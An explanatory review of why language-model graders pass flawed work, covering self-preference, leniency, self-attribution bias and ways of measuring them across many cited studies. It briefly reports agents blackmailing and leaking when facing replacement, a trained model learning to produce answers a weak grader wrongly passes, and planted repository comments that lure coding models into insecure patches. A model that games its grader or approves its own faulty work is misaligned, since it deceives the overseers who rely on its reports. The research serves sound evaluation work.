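# Why language models pass their own flawed work, and whether grading by separate criteria helps

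## What happens when a model grades its own work

Large language models (LLMs) now judge a good deal of what language models produce, including essays, computer code, medical advice and web pages. Practitioners call this "LLM-as-a-judge". It is cheap compared with human review, and a model will rate qualities such as clarity or taste that no software test can settle. The *generator* is the model that produces the work, and the *grader* is the model that judges it. The grader is often the generator itself, but it can also be a fresh copy of the generator or a different model.

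In March 2026, Anthropic published *Harness design for long-running application development*, an engineering report by Prithvi Rajasekaran of its Labs team. Rajasekaran wanted Claude, Anthropic's model, to build whole applications over several hours without human help. Agents (models that work in a loop, using tools) tended to praise their own output confidently even when a person could see that it was mediocre. This was worst in visual design, which has no equivalent of a pass-or-fail software test. Rajasekaran therefore gave the checking to a separate agent, which clicked through the running application as a user would, but reported that "out of the box, Claude is a poor QA [quality assurance] agent." In early runs, the checking agent found legitimate faults, talked itself into thinking they were minor, and approved the work anyway.

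This account is one engineer's reading of logs. Rajasekaran gave no counts and compared the testing agent's verdicts with a personal opinion of the work. Those verdicts seemed reasonable to Rajasekaran only after the agent had explicit grading criteria and its instructions had been rewritten several times. But the anecdote involves more than one problem, and fixing one might not fix the others.

### Where models grade models, and what a false pass costs

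A *false pass* is a passing verdict on work that should fail, or on a single requirement that the work does not meet. The harm it causes depends on who acts on the verdict.

When a model favors its own answers while grading a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to compare models, it distorts the ranking. HealthBench contains 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 grading requirements, far too many for doctors to check by hand each time a new model appears, so a model checks them. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that graders' preference for their own answers skewed HealthBench scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of graders did, which could be enough to reorder the leading models. Because HealthBench has no answer key, the study used the majority vote of five models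 as its reference. These figures therefore measure how far a grader differed from the panel, whose own grades may be wrong.

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce whatever earns a reward, so passing a flawed answer during training teaches the model to repeat the flaw. For open-ended tasks, many developers now base the reward on a grader that checks each answer against a list of requirements. The grader can even be the model being trained. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese family of open models, describes this set-up for tasks that are hard to verify.

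In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked how a fallible grader affects a model over time. They trained a small model on medical questions, with the inexpensive GPT-4o mini as grader. Every 20 steps, they gave the model a separate medical test and had both GPT-4o mini and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark the answers. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the score from GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72%. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in the grader would have shifted its whole curve up or down without making the two curves diverge. They think the model was learning to produce answers that GPT-4o mini wrongly passed. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "Vacuous Credit" for one kind of false pass, in which an answer scores high on a requirement but lacks the information or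 action required.

A model can still benefit from training on its own grades, even if they are biased, at least for a while. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model write its own safety exercises and grade its own answers. On an outside test in which an email agent faces replacement, the model's rate of unethical actions such as blackmail and leaking fell from 79.1% to 3.8%.

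A false pass matters more in code review, because it puts the defect into the product. Coding agents write a patch and then review their own pull request (the proposal to merge the patch into shared code). In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this step by planting comments in code repositories to lure models into writing insecure code. They kept only the insecure patches and asked the models whether to approve them, so every approval was a false pass.

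Finally, agents check their own work to decide whether they have finished. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for a feature of its agent platform, describes a grader that scores each requirement in a separate context window, so it does not see the main agent's working conversation. The agent stops if the grader finds the requirements satisfied and otherwise revises, by default for up to three rounds. A false pass ends the job early and leaves the user to find the flaw. In the music program that Claude built for Rajasekaran, the testing agent caught a recording button that switched on and off but captured no sound.

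Graders' most common error appears to be accepting unfinished work. In *OSReward* (2026), which tested graders on agents that operate a computer through its screen, this was every grader's most common error and made up two-thirds of all errors.

### Three ways to ask for a judgment

Suppose a model has built a web page for a bakery. The text is legible and the page loads quickly, but the "Order" button does nothing and the layout is an unaltered stock template. There are three common ways to ask a grader about the page.

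The simplest way to grade is to ask for a *holistic grade*, one score or verdict for the whole work. The grader looks at the bakery page and answers, say, 7 out of 10. That number combines the grader's judgments of the button and the layout in unknown proportions, and it doesn't show whether the grader clicked the button. Graders also use different scales, so one model may give a 7 to work that another would give a 5.

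A developer can instead show the model the bakery page next to a second page and ask which is better. This pairwise comparison needs no scale, but it gives only a relative answer. If the second page has a dead button too, one of the two broken pages may still win. The order of the pages can also sway the result, so Pombal and colleagues ran every comparison twice, with the order swapped, and counted it as a tie if the two runs produced different winners.

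The remaining format breaks the question up. A *criterion* is one separately judged requirement, answered yes or no or scored on its own scale, and *rubric decomposition* means replacing one vague standard ("is this a good page?") with a list of criteria that a grader judges separately and a rule then combines. For the bakery the list might run:

- Does the "Order" button open an order form?
- Does the layout depart from the stock template?
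- Is the text legible on a phone?
- Does the page load within two seconds?

The grader can judge the criteria one at a time, as in the self-graded training of Zhang and colleagues, or all at once, as in the work of Yang and colleagues. Either way, the answers then have to be combined. Yang and colleagues add up the weights of the criteria that the work meets and divide by the total weight. With four equally weighted criteria, a correct grader gives the bakery page 2 out of 4, or 0.5. If the grader wrongly passes the page on the button criterion, the score rises to 0.75.

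Whether the false pass matters depends on the *pass rule*, the fixed rule that turns the verdicts on the criteria into an overall pass or fail. If the rule requires three of the four criteria, the false pass is enough to put the bakery's page live with no way to order bread. If it requires all four, the page still fails on its layout, so the wrong verdict on the button doesn't change the result in this case.

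### Four faults that look alike

Suppose a careful human tester would give the bakery page 4 out of 10, and the model that built it gives it 7. The 7 is too high, but we can't tell from the score alone which of four faults produced it.

*Leniency* means judging work too favourably, regardless of who wrote it. A purely lenient grader gives a 7 to its own bakery page, a rival model's and a human designer's when all three have the same dead button. *OSReward* found leniency in most of the graders it tested. Wrongful acceptances outnumbered wrongful rejections by three to one, and by about two to one among the strongest graders. A smaller group of graders was strict.

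Overall accuracy is a poor measure of leniency. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash with a basic prompt and DeepSeek V4 Pro with a long one both reached 93.7% accuracy, with 76 errors each. About 97% of Gemini's errors were lenient, compared with 29% of DeepSeek's.

*Self-preference* means judging one's own output more favourably than its quality warrants, compared with how one judges the output of others. The comparison matters because, as Pombal and colleagues point out, a grader that often overrates its own work may overrate everyone's. They also note that a model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. For example, a grader might give its own bakery page 5 and a rival's page 3 when both are equally broken and deserve 4. Its average score is correct, so it isn't lenient overall, but it still ranks its own page above an equally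 bad one.

A model can grade accurately overall and still favor its own work. When Pombal and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether programs would pass particular tests, it was right 97% of the time. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly predict a pass if it had written the program itself as it was if an unrelated model had.

*Self-attribution bias* means rating the same work higher because the conversation presents it as something the grader has just done. The model gives the bakery page 4 when it sees the page in a new conversation, but 7 when asked to rate it in the same conversation, straight after building it. A taste for its own style can't explain the difference, because the style is identical in both cases. In one experiment by Khullar and colleagues, this change of setting made a model five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. The bias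 came from the work appearing in the model's own earlier turn, and merely telling the grader "you wrote this" had little effect.

A grader can have self-preference without any such cue. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied models grading answers to medical questions without being told which model wrote each answer, and every grader ranked its own answer more favourably than outside graders ranked that same answer. Revealing the names made the effect slightly smaller, whereas deliberate favouritism would be expected to make it larger. A grader might also treat its own and its rival's bakery pages alike in fresh conversations, but grade its own more leniently when the request directly follows its work. The two faults seem to overlap somewhat in real models, since Khullar and colleagues found that self-attribution bias was strongest when the grader had produced the work, and often weak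 or absent when they put another model's work in the grader's earlier turn.

The last fault, *critique–verdict mismatch*, occurs when a grader describes a serious problem in its written comments but does not reflect it in its score or verdict. For example, the grader writes that the "Order" button is dead and no customer can buy anything, and then awards 7. This can be spotted by comparing the grader's comments with its score, without knowing who built the page. A lenient grader that never clicked the button would also award 7, but it would write that all the controls work, so the false pass would involve no mismatch. A grader can also produce mismatches without being lenient in general. If it gives every page 5 whatever it writes in its comments, it will overrate the broken pages and underrate the good ones, and its scores may be about right on average.

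In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 23 packages of research material and ran an automated auditor over them. One kind of error was a claim recommending an approach that the package's own records listed as a dead end. The auditor flagged this contradiction as critical in 22 of the 23 packages, but in all 22 it scored the relevant quality 3 or 4 out of 5, where its instructions called for a 1 or a 2.

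The agents that praised their own mediocre designs in Rajasekaran's report could have been lenient, self-preferring or swayed by having just done the work, and we can't tell which from the report. The testing agent's error is easier to identify. It approved work after naming its faults, which is a mismatch by definition, and it was a separate agent, so it was not looking back at its own earlier turns. It may also have favoured Claude's work in particular, but we can't tell because the report describes no tests on anyone else's. Rajasekaran suspected that models are generous towards model-made output more broadly.

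Rubric decomposition is a popular remedy for these faults, but the case for it differs from fault to fault. Asking whether the "Order" button opens a form leaves a lenient grader less room for generosity than asking whether the page is good. A mechanical pass rule could stop a grader from naming a fatal flaw and then passing the page anyway. It is less clear how a list of criteria would reduce self-attribution bias, since the list changes neither who built the page nor where the page appears in the conversation. A self-preferring grader can also give itself the benefit of the doubt on four small questions, just as it can on one large one. Which of these faults does rubric decomposition reduce, and by how much?

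## How to measure whether a grader is too generous to itself

Determining whether a grader is too generous to itself requires a separate number for each fault. The simplest way to get those numbers is to start with work whose quality is already known.

### Rates from work with known answers

Code is the easiest to check, because a unit test can run a program on a fixed input and compare the output with the correct one. A short script can also check some written instructions, such as "use no commas". Pombal and colleagues used both kinds of check. They took 541 prompts with checkable instructions from the IFEval benchmark and 177 programming problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, and turned each instruction or test into a yes-or-no criterion for the graders.

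Other work needs expert labels, which take a long time to produce. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 200 person-hours for labelling the comments that five models wrote on students' programs.

When the true labels are known, three rates describe a grader. The *true positive rate* is the share of good work that it passes. The *true negative rate* is the share of bad work that it fails. The *false-pass rate* is the share of bad work that it passes, so it equals one minus the true negative rate. Suppose a grader checks 100 bakery pages with a working "Order" button and 100 with a broken one. If it passes 95 of the working pages and 40 of the broken ones, its true positive rate is 95%, its true negative rate is 60% and its false-pass rate is 40%.

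To detect self-preference, we also need to know who built the broken pages.

### The self-preference ratio

Pombal and colleagues calculate the false-pass rate twice, once on the grader's own failures and once on other models' failures, and divide:

self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on the grader's own failures ÷ average false-pass rate on unrelated models' failures

If a grader passes 30 of 100 failures of its own and 20 of 100 failures by others, the ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.20 = 1.5, so it is one and a half times as likely to miss a failure when the work is its own. A grader that passes 60 of 100 in both cases has a ratio of 1.0. It has no self-preference, but it is unfit for use because it passes most of the bad work.

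The calculation excludes good work, so a model can't raise its ratio just by producing better answers than its rivals. The "unrelated" models exclude any from the grader's own family (for example, a smaller OpenAI model when the grader is GPT-5). A grader may favour those models too, so counting them as unrelated would hide part of the effect.

The ratio can still mislead, as some of the raw rates behind Pombal and colleagues' results show:

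| Grader and task | Own failures passed | Others' failures passed | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, code | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 36.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, code | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5, written instructions | 21.9% | 14.9% | 1.47 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, written instructions | 98.6% | 95.8% | 1.03 | 2.8 |

On code, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed the same share of their own failures. The ratio of that share to the share of others' failures passed is about twelve times as high for GPT-5, because it passed so few of the others'. Small changes in such a low rate change the ratio a lot. If GPT-5 had passed 3.8% of the others' failures instead of 1.9%, its ratio would have halved to 10, although it would still have been far better than Haiku at catching others' failures. The gap between the two shares in percentage points is less sensitive to such changes.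 By that measure GPT-5 is still more generous to itself, but its gap is only a little over twice Haiku's.

A large denominator causes the opposite problem by limiting how high the ratio can go. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, passed nearly every failure. Since no rate can exceed 100%, its ratio could not have risen above 1.04 however much it favoured its own work. A ratio near 1 is therefore weak evidence that a very lenient grader is fair.

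Small samples also make the ratio imprecise. GPT-5 broke only 32 of the written instructions and wrongly passed itself on 7 of them. Its ratio was 1.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53, which is consistent with either strong self-preference or none. Reports of the ratio should therefore include both rates and the counts.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Where there is no answer key, one way to measure self-preference is to show a grader its own answer beside a rival's and count how often it picks its own. This count can overstate the bias, because a model that writes the best answers should pick them. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the model Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw gap between its ratings of its own selections and its ratings of others', but nearly every other grader also placed its selections among the best. After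 the analysis adjusted for quality and for differences between graders, no significant self-preference remained.

A better method holds one answer fixed and changes the grader. Several models rank the same set of answers, and for each answer the developer compares its own model's ranking with everyone else's:

rank bias = average rank from outside graders − rank from the answer's own model

The bias is the average rank outsiders give an answer minus the rank its own model gives it. First place is rank 1, so a positive bias means the model places its answer higher than outsiders do. If outsiders rank an answer fourth on average and its own model ranks it third, the bias is +1. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cancels out.

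*The Judge Is Not Impartial* used this measure on 620 questions from practising doctors. Eight models answered every question and then ranked all eight answers. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the outsiders did. Counting wins would have given a very different picture:

- Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals' answers. Outsiders also thought highly of these answers and put them at about 2.0 on average, so the bias was only +0.97.
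- GPT-5.6 Sol beat 89.5% of rivals in its own rankings, which works out at an average place of about 1.7. Outsiders put the same answers at about 4.7, a bias of +2.94.
- Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of its rivals' answers, which looks modest, but it still had a bias of +0.32.

These biases aren't fully comparable. Claude Opus 5 could hardly have scored more than +1, because its answers were already near the top. And a model with poor answers can appear to favor itself just by grading carelessly. A model that ranked eight answers at random would put its own at 4.5 on average. Outsiders put Qwen's answers at about 7.0, so random ranking would have given Qwen a bias of about +2.5. Its actual bias of +0.32 could therefore be noise in its judgment. Noise doesn't explain the biases of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Outsiders placed GPT-5.6 Sol's answers near the middle, so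 random ranking would have given it almost no bias, and it would have pushed Claude Opus 5's bias below zero.

Ranks can't show whether a grader is lenient, because some answer has to come last however generous the grader is. Scores can, but they depend on both the grader's overall strictness and its preference for its own work. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower (out of 5) than outside graders did, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher because it graded other models' answers even more strictly.

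*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from real requests to scientific agents, removes the strictness with two subtractions:

score bias = (grader's score for itself − its average score for others) − (peers' score for that model − peers' average score for others)

Suppose a grader gives itself 8 and the others 6, while its peers give it 7 and the others 6. Its lead is 2 points by its own scores and 1 point by its peers' scores, so the excess is 1 point. By this formula, Grok 4.5 had an excess of only 0.11, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was 0.83, roughly twice the gap between the first and second models on the leaderboard.

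*Beyond the Surface* (2025) applies the same idea to pairwise comparisons. It takes the probability that a grader picks its own answer and subtracts the probability that a neutral "gold" grader picks that answer.

All of these methods treat other models' opinions as the truth. If those models share a bias, such as overrating long and confident answers, a grader without it will look biased. A review by doctors might have settled this for the medical rankings, but it was still incomplete when *The Judge Is Not Impartial* appeared.

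### Deserved and harmful self-preference

Tasks with checkable answers avoid that problem. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used such tasks to test how much of a model's preference for its own answers is justified. They used 11 graders from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each grader compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models, which ranged from a tiny Llama model to GPT-4o, so results were comparable across graders. The tasks were 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions (from MMLU) and short programming exercises (MBPP+). Each grader judged every pair of answers in both orders.

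Chen and colleagues first counted how often a grader chose its own answer. They then kept only the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was correct, and calculated two more rates:

- The deserved share: of the times the grader chose its own answer, how often was that answer the correct one?
- The harmful rate: of the times its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, how often did the grader choose its own anyway?

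On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 55% of all comparisons. Its deserved share was about 97%, and its harmful rate was 86%.

The last two figures are compatible, despite appearances, because they have different denominators. A strong model might be right in 95 of 100 comparisons where only one answer is right. If it chooses its own answer in all 95 and in 4 of the 5 it got wrong, then 95 of its 99 votes for itself (96%) are deserved, while its harmful rate is 4 out of 5 (80%). The 96% is reassuring if the model is used to rank models on a benchmark, but the 80% is what matters if its job is to catch its own mistakes.

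Models that solved more problems also chose their own answers more often (correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 on the three tasks) and judged more accurately. On the mathematics and factual questions, they also tended to have higher harmful rates when they were wrong.

The 86% is shaky, though. It is a plain average of seven rates, one for each rival. The rate against GPT-4o is 53%, but five of the others are exactly 100%, which suggests that each of those five is based on only a handful of cases. A strong model makes few mistakes on these problems, so there are few to count. The same model's 73% on the factual questions is based on more errors.

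Chen and colleagues also found that reasoning before the verdict lowered the harmful rate. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-32B's rate was 71% when it answered at once and 56% when it reasoned step by step first. A version trained to reason at length had a rate of 35%.

### How much survives a control

A deeper weakness of the harmful rate is that it covers only questions the grader got wrong, and a model that can't solve a problem often can't recognise the solution either. Similarly, a student who has to choose between their own wrong answer and a correct one, and can't tell which is right, will pick the wrong one half the time by guessing, even if they don't favour their own work.

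Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for this. They take a question on which the grader's answer lost to a rival's and record the probability that the grader votes for its own answer. Then they replace that answer with another model's answer that also lost to the same rival, and ask again. The grader has no answer of its own to favour in the second comparison, but the question is just as hard. The measure is the difference:

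surplus = probability of voting for its own wrong answer − probability of voting for another model's wrong answer

On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54%, compared with about 34% for other models' wrong answers, a gap of about 20 points. Llama-3.2-3B showed no self-preference, with an average of 31% for its own wrong answers and slightly more for other models'.

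Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier sets of experiments in this way, including those of Chen and colleagues and of *Beyond the Surface*, with 37,448 evaluation pairs in total. On average, the substitute answers accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the results remained statistically significant, and 44% showed no bias or a negative one. On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo instead gave other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more than their own.

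The 10.4% average includes many small models that were mostly guessing, so it doesn't represent a strong grader. Larger models kept more of their bias, and Qwen2.5-72B kept over a third of its original score in mathematics. On the factual questions, 7 of the 11 graders still had a significant surplus, and Llama-3.3-70B's was 23 points. Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

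The control also assumes that the two wrong answers are equally convincing. If a strong model's mistake is subtle and the substitute's is obvious, the grader would favour its own answer for reasons unrelated to authorship. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes that had reached the same wrong final answer, and the results were broadly similar but less precise. For open-ended tasks, they relied on other models to decide which answer was worse, so the control is less reliable there.

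Pombal and colleagues tried a related check on code, counting only tests that both GPT-5's program and one other model's program failed. GPT-5's ratio was still 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain these ratios.

The benefit of step-by-step reasoning looks less certain under the control. On the factual questions, reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's surplus from 10 points to slightly below zero, but on mathematics it raised Qwen2.5-14B's from about −3 to 18. Chen and colleagues may have been measuring better judgment in general, which is useful but doesn't fix self-preference.

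### Leniency behind a high agreement rate

Leniency can be hard to see in numeric scores. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked 12 graders to score a preferred and a rejected response to each of 5,000 prompts, rating each response on its own. On a ten-point scale, some of the strongest graders gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. A rejected response is only the worse of two and may be quite good, so these scores don't prove leniency, but they leave little room to separate good work from bad. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the preferred response higher in 50% of pairs and tied the two in another 42%. Scores also changed between runs, and even the most consistent graders gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time.

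Leniency is easier to measure when graders give yes-or-no verdicts that can be compared with expert labels. Jain and colleagues had 14 models write comments to help high-school students fix 366 incorrect Python programs, then had the same models judge whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models. Most graders accepted more than 96% of the valid comments (the true positive rate) but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones (the true negative rate). Over a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 graders.

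Overall agreement with the experts would have hidden this, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. In a set of 1,000 comments, that means 925 valid and 75 invalid. A grader that passes 96% of the valid comments and rejects 25% of the invalid ones gets 888 and about 19 right, so it agrees with the experts 91% of the time. A grader that passes everything without reading it agrees 92.5% of the time, so a developer who chose by agreement would pick it over the first.

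A strict grader can also wrongly reject good work. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of bad comments, 53.5%, but had the lowest true positive rate, accepting 83.8% of good comments. When bad comments are this rare, a grader like that rejects far more good comments than bad ones.

One of the two fixes Jain and colleagues tried was a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least 4 of the 14 graders reject it. This raised the true negative rate from 19.2% under a majority vote to only 30.9%, because a vote can't catch a fault that nearly every grader misses.

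Their other repair is a regression that leaves the individual verdicts alone and corrects the total. It rests on one equation. If q is the true share of valid comments, then

share passed = q × true positive rate + (1 − q) × false-pass rate

In the example above, the grader passes about 944 of the 1,000 comments, or 94.4%. Its true positive rate is 96% and its false-pass rate is 75%. Solving for q gives (0.944 − 0.75) ÷ (0.96 − 0.75), or about 92%, close to the true 92.5%. Jain and colleagues fitted this equation jointly to all 14 comment writers and all 14 graders, using the human labels to estimate the graders' rates. With five labelled sets of comments, the largest error in the estimated share of valid comments was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the best veto. With no labelled sets, it was 15.8 points, so the method needs human labels.

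The correction is sensitive to small errors when a grader is very lenient. Dividing by 0.21 turns a one-point error in the share passed into an error of almost five points in the estimate. The correction also can't identify which comments are bad, so it is useful for comparing models but not for a student reading one comment.

More seriously, the regression assumes that a grader's error rates are the same whoever wrote the work, which is false when the grader favours its own. On code, GPT-5 passed 1.9% of other models' failed programs but 38% of its own. A correction calibrated only on other models' programs would count most of GPT-5's false passes as correct, so the labelled sample has to include the grader's own work.

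## Why a model favours text it wrote

A grader can favour its own work even when nobody tells it which work that is, so it must be responding to something in the text. It may recognise its own writing and prefer it for that reason. It may prefer any text it finds easy to predict, which its own text usually is. Or the false belief that caused a mistake may also stop it from noticing the mistake.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Rewriting the bakery page in a different style might stop a grader from recognising the page as its own, but it won't help if the grader lacks the right answer.

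### Recognition

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail datasets. The researchers then showed each model its own summary next to one by a person or another model, and asked in separate prompts which it had written and which it preferred. The score for each question is the average probability the model gave to its own summary, so 0.5 means guessing on the first question and no preference on the second.

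GPT-4 scored 0.672 on XSUM and 0.747 on CNN/DailyMail for recognising its own summaries, and 0.705 and 0.912 for preferring them. Some of that preference was deserved, but human raters chose GPT-4's summaries over GPT-3.5's only 57% of the time, and over Llama 2's 63%.

Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further on a narrow task) to pick out its own summaries. The training never asked which summary was better. They also trained separate copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer or the more readable summary. These are some of the results on XSUM:

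| Training given to GPT-3.5 | Recognition | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 |
| Pick its own summary, 10 examples | 0.674 | 0.657 |
| Pick its own summary, 500 examples | 0.896 | 0.898 |
| Pick its own summary, 500 examples from CNN/DailyMail | 0.764 | 0.787 |
| Pick the more readable summary | 0.405 | 0.399 |

The two scores rose and fell together, even when the training and test articles came from different collections. Llama 2's results were less regular. After training on 500 examples from XSUM, its recognition score on that collection was 0.454, slightly worse than guessing.

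This correlation is weaker evidence for recognition than it looks. Panickssery and colleagues treated the copies of GPT-3.5 trained on unrelated tasks as a check that nothing else about the training explained the link, since those copies fell on the same line as the others. But when one copy learned to pick the longer summary in CNN/DailyMail, its recognition score there fell from 0.481 to 0.169 and its self-preference from 0.431 to 0.188. All the prompts had nearly the same form, with two summaries and a request to answer "1" or "2", so the model may simply have kept picking the longer summary whatever the question was. A model trained to pick its own summary may likewise keep picking it when asked which is better, in which case the two scores would move together without either causing the other.

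Panickssery and colleagues considered whether fine-tuning had improved the summaries, which would make the preference deserved. Where training had not damaged the summaries, graders slightly favoured the old ones, giving the new ones an average preference of 0.46. Panickssery and colleagues also acknowledged that a correlation can't prove their hypothesis, and suggested disguising the text as a further test.

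Mahbub and Feng (2025) ran that test in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. Their models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, giving a short reason for each choice. Each model then compared its own answer with another model's, and Mahbub and Feng looked at the cases where only the other model's answer was correct. If recognition causes self-preference, disguising the model's own answer should lead the model to choose the correct one more often.

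In one experiment, an outside model replaced two words of the grader's own answer with synonyms. Mistral Small then chose the right answer in 34% of cases, up from 27%, and Kimi K2 did so in 32%, up from 29%. The edits had less effect when a model was comparing two other models' answers, and human raters saw no difference in quality across 500 examples, so the edits probably didn't work by making the answers worse.

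But Mistral Small chose its own wrong answer over the right one in 73% of cases, even though it identified its own answers only 8% of the time. A model might respond to its own style without being able to identify the text as its own. If so, asking it which text it wrote doesn't measure the supposed cause of the bias.

Pombal and colleagues found a link between recognition and self-preference in newer models too. They asked nine open models whether they had written each output, then calculated the self-preference ratio separately for "yes" and "no" answers. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for programs that the models recognised as their own and 0.72 for their other programs. On written instructions, the difference was small (1.16 and 1.09). Here too, it is unclear whether recognition causes the preference, since a model may say it wrote a program because the program looks right to it.

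### Familiarity

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating how likely each possible next word is. It can make the same estimates for text that somebody else wrote, and *perplexity* summarises how unlikely the words of that text are by those estimates. Suppose a model gives the four words of the slogan "Fresh bread baked daily" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. They multiply to 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. A perplexity of 4 is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely words each time.

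Now suppose the model reads "Loaves born before dawn" and gives the words probabilities of 1/10, 1/100, 1/100 and 1/1,000. The perplexity is 100. (Real models work with fragments of words, but the calculation is the same.) A model tends to write words it gives a high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that graders favour low-perplexity text whoever wrote it. If predictability is the cause, rather than recognition of its own writing, a grader should rate another writer's text as highly as its own when both are equally predictable.

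One study used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses. Of the eight graders tested, GPT-4 had the largest bias toward its own responses. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. Its biased choices often involved style rather than factual errors. For example, when a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. People preferred GPT-3.5's response, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

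Wataoka and colleagues tested six open models and grouped the pairs of responses by how much the two responses differed in perplexity. Most of the models favoured the more predictable response, and four did so more strongly than people did. The researchers then separated the pairs that included the grader's own response from those that didn't. At similar differences in perplexity, four of the six models chose much the same way in both groups, as the familiarity explanation predicts.

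Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so they couldn't test the explanation on the model with the largest bias. They added newer Llama models, which also responded to perplexity more strongly than people did, but the dataset had no human verdicts on those models' own responses. An older model, oasst-pythia-12b, also fits the explanation poorly, because it favoured predictable text more than people did yet slightly undervalued its own.

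A year later, *Beyond the Surface* tested the role of style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in a pair in the same "attractive" or "humorous" style. When Llama-3.1-8B compared its answers with those of the larger Llama-3.1-70B, its self-preference bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points after the "attractive" rewrite. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's bias fell from 8.4 to 5.9 points after the "humorous" one. The remaining bias may come from the content of the answers rather than their style.

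Fine-tuning two different models on the same conversations also reduced their biases, from 10.5 to 2.1 points in one and from 2.1 to 1.1 in the other. This training should make the models write more alike, so each one's text becomes more familiar to the other. But it may also make them judge more alike, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity.

Rewriting also can't show whether recognition or familiarity causes the preference, because it removes the author's style and changes the text's perplexity at the same time. Even the two-word edits have this problem. Mahbub and Feng chose them because research on detecting machine-written text had found that small edits change a text's perplexity most for the model that wrote it.

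A cleaner test compares the grader's own work with other work of similar perplexity. Pombal and colleagues approximated this by sorting outputs into four groups by how predictable they were to each grader. In the most predictable group, the self-preference ratio for code was still 1.48 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61). The ratio was close to 1 for written instructions and medical answers, but these open models showed little self-preference on those tasks anyway. The other groups contained too few of the graders' own outputs to be informative.

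*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also found that, when answers were in different languages, a grader's preference was only weakly correlated with the difference in perplexity. The correlation was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9–16% of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the grader was more likely to choose an English answer if the alternative was in Chinese than if both were in English.

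Familiarity probably contributes to self-preference, then, but the claim of Wataoka and colleagues that it is the essence of the bias looks too strong.

### Shared error

Suppose the model that built the bakery page consistently answers as if spelt contained no gluten, when in fact it does. The model therefore lists a spelt loaf under "gluten-free". If we then ask the same model whether every loaf in that section is free of gluten, it makes the same mistake and passes the page.

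A model that approves a mistake in its own work would approve the same mistake just as readily in someone else's. It applies the same standard to both, but its own work benefits more because it contains so many of the mistakes the model can't detect.

A model can have a high self-preference ratio even if it judges all text by the same standard, because it misses errors that rest on its own false beliefs. Suppose a model's false beliefs account for 30 of its 100 failures, other models' sharing of those beliefs accounts for only 5 of their 100 failures, and the model catches all the rest. It then passes 30% of its own failures and 5% of the others', which gives a ratio of 6.

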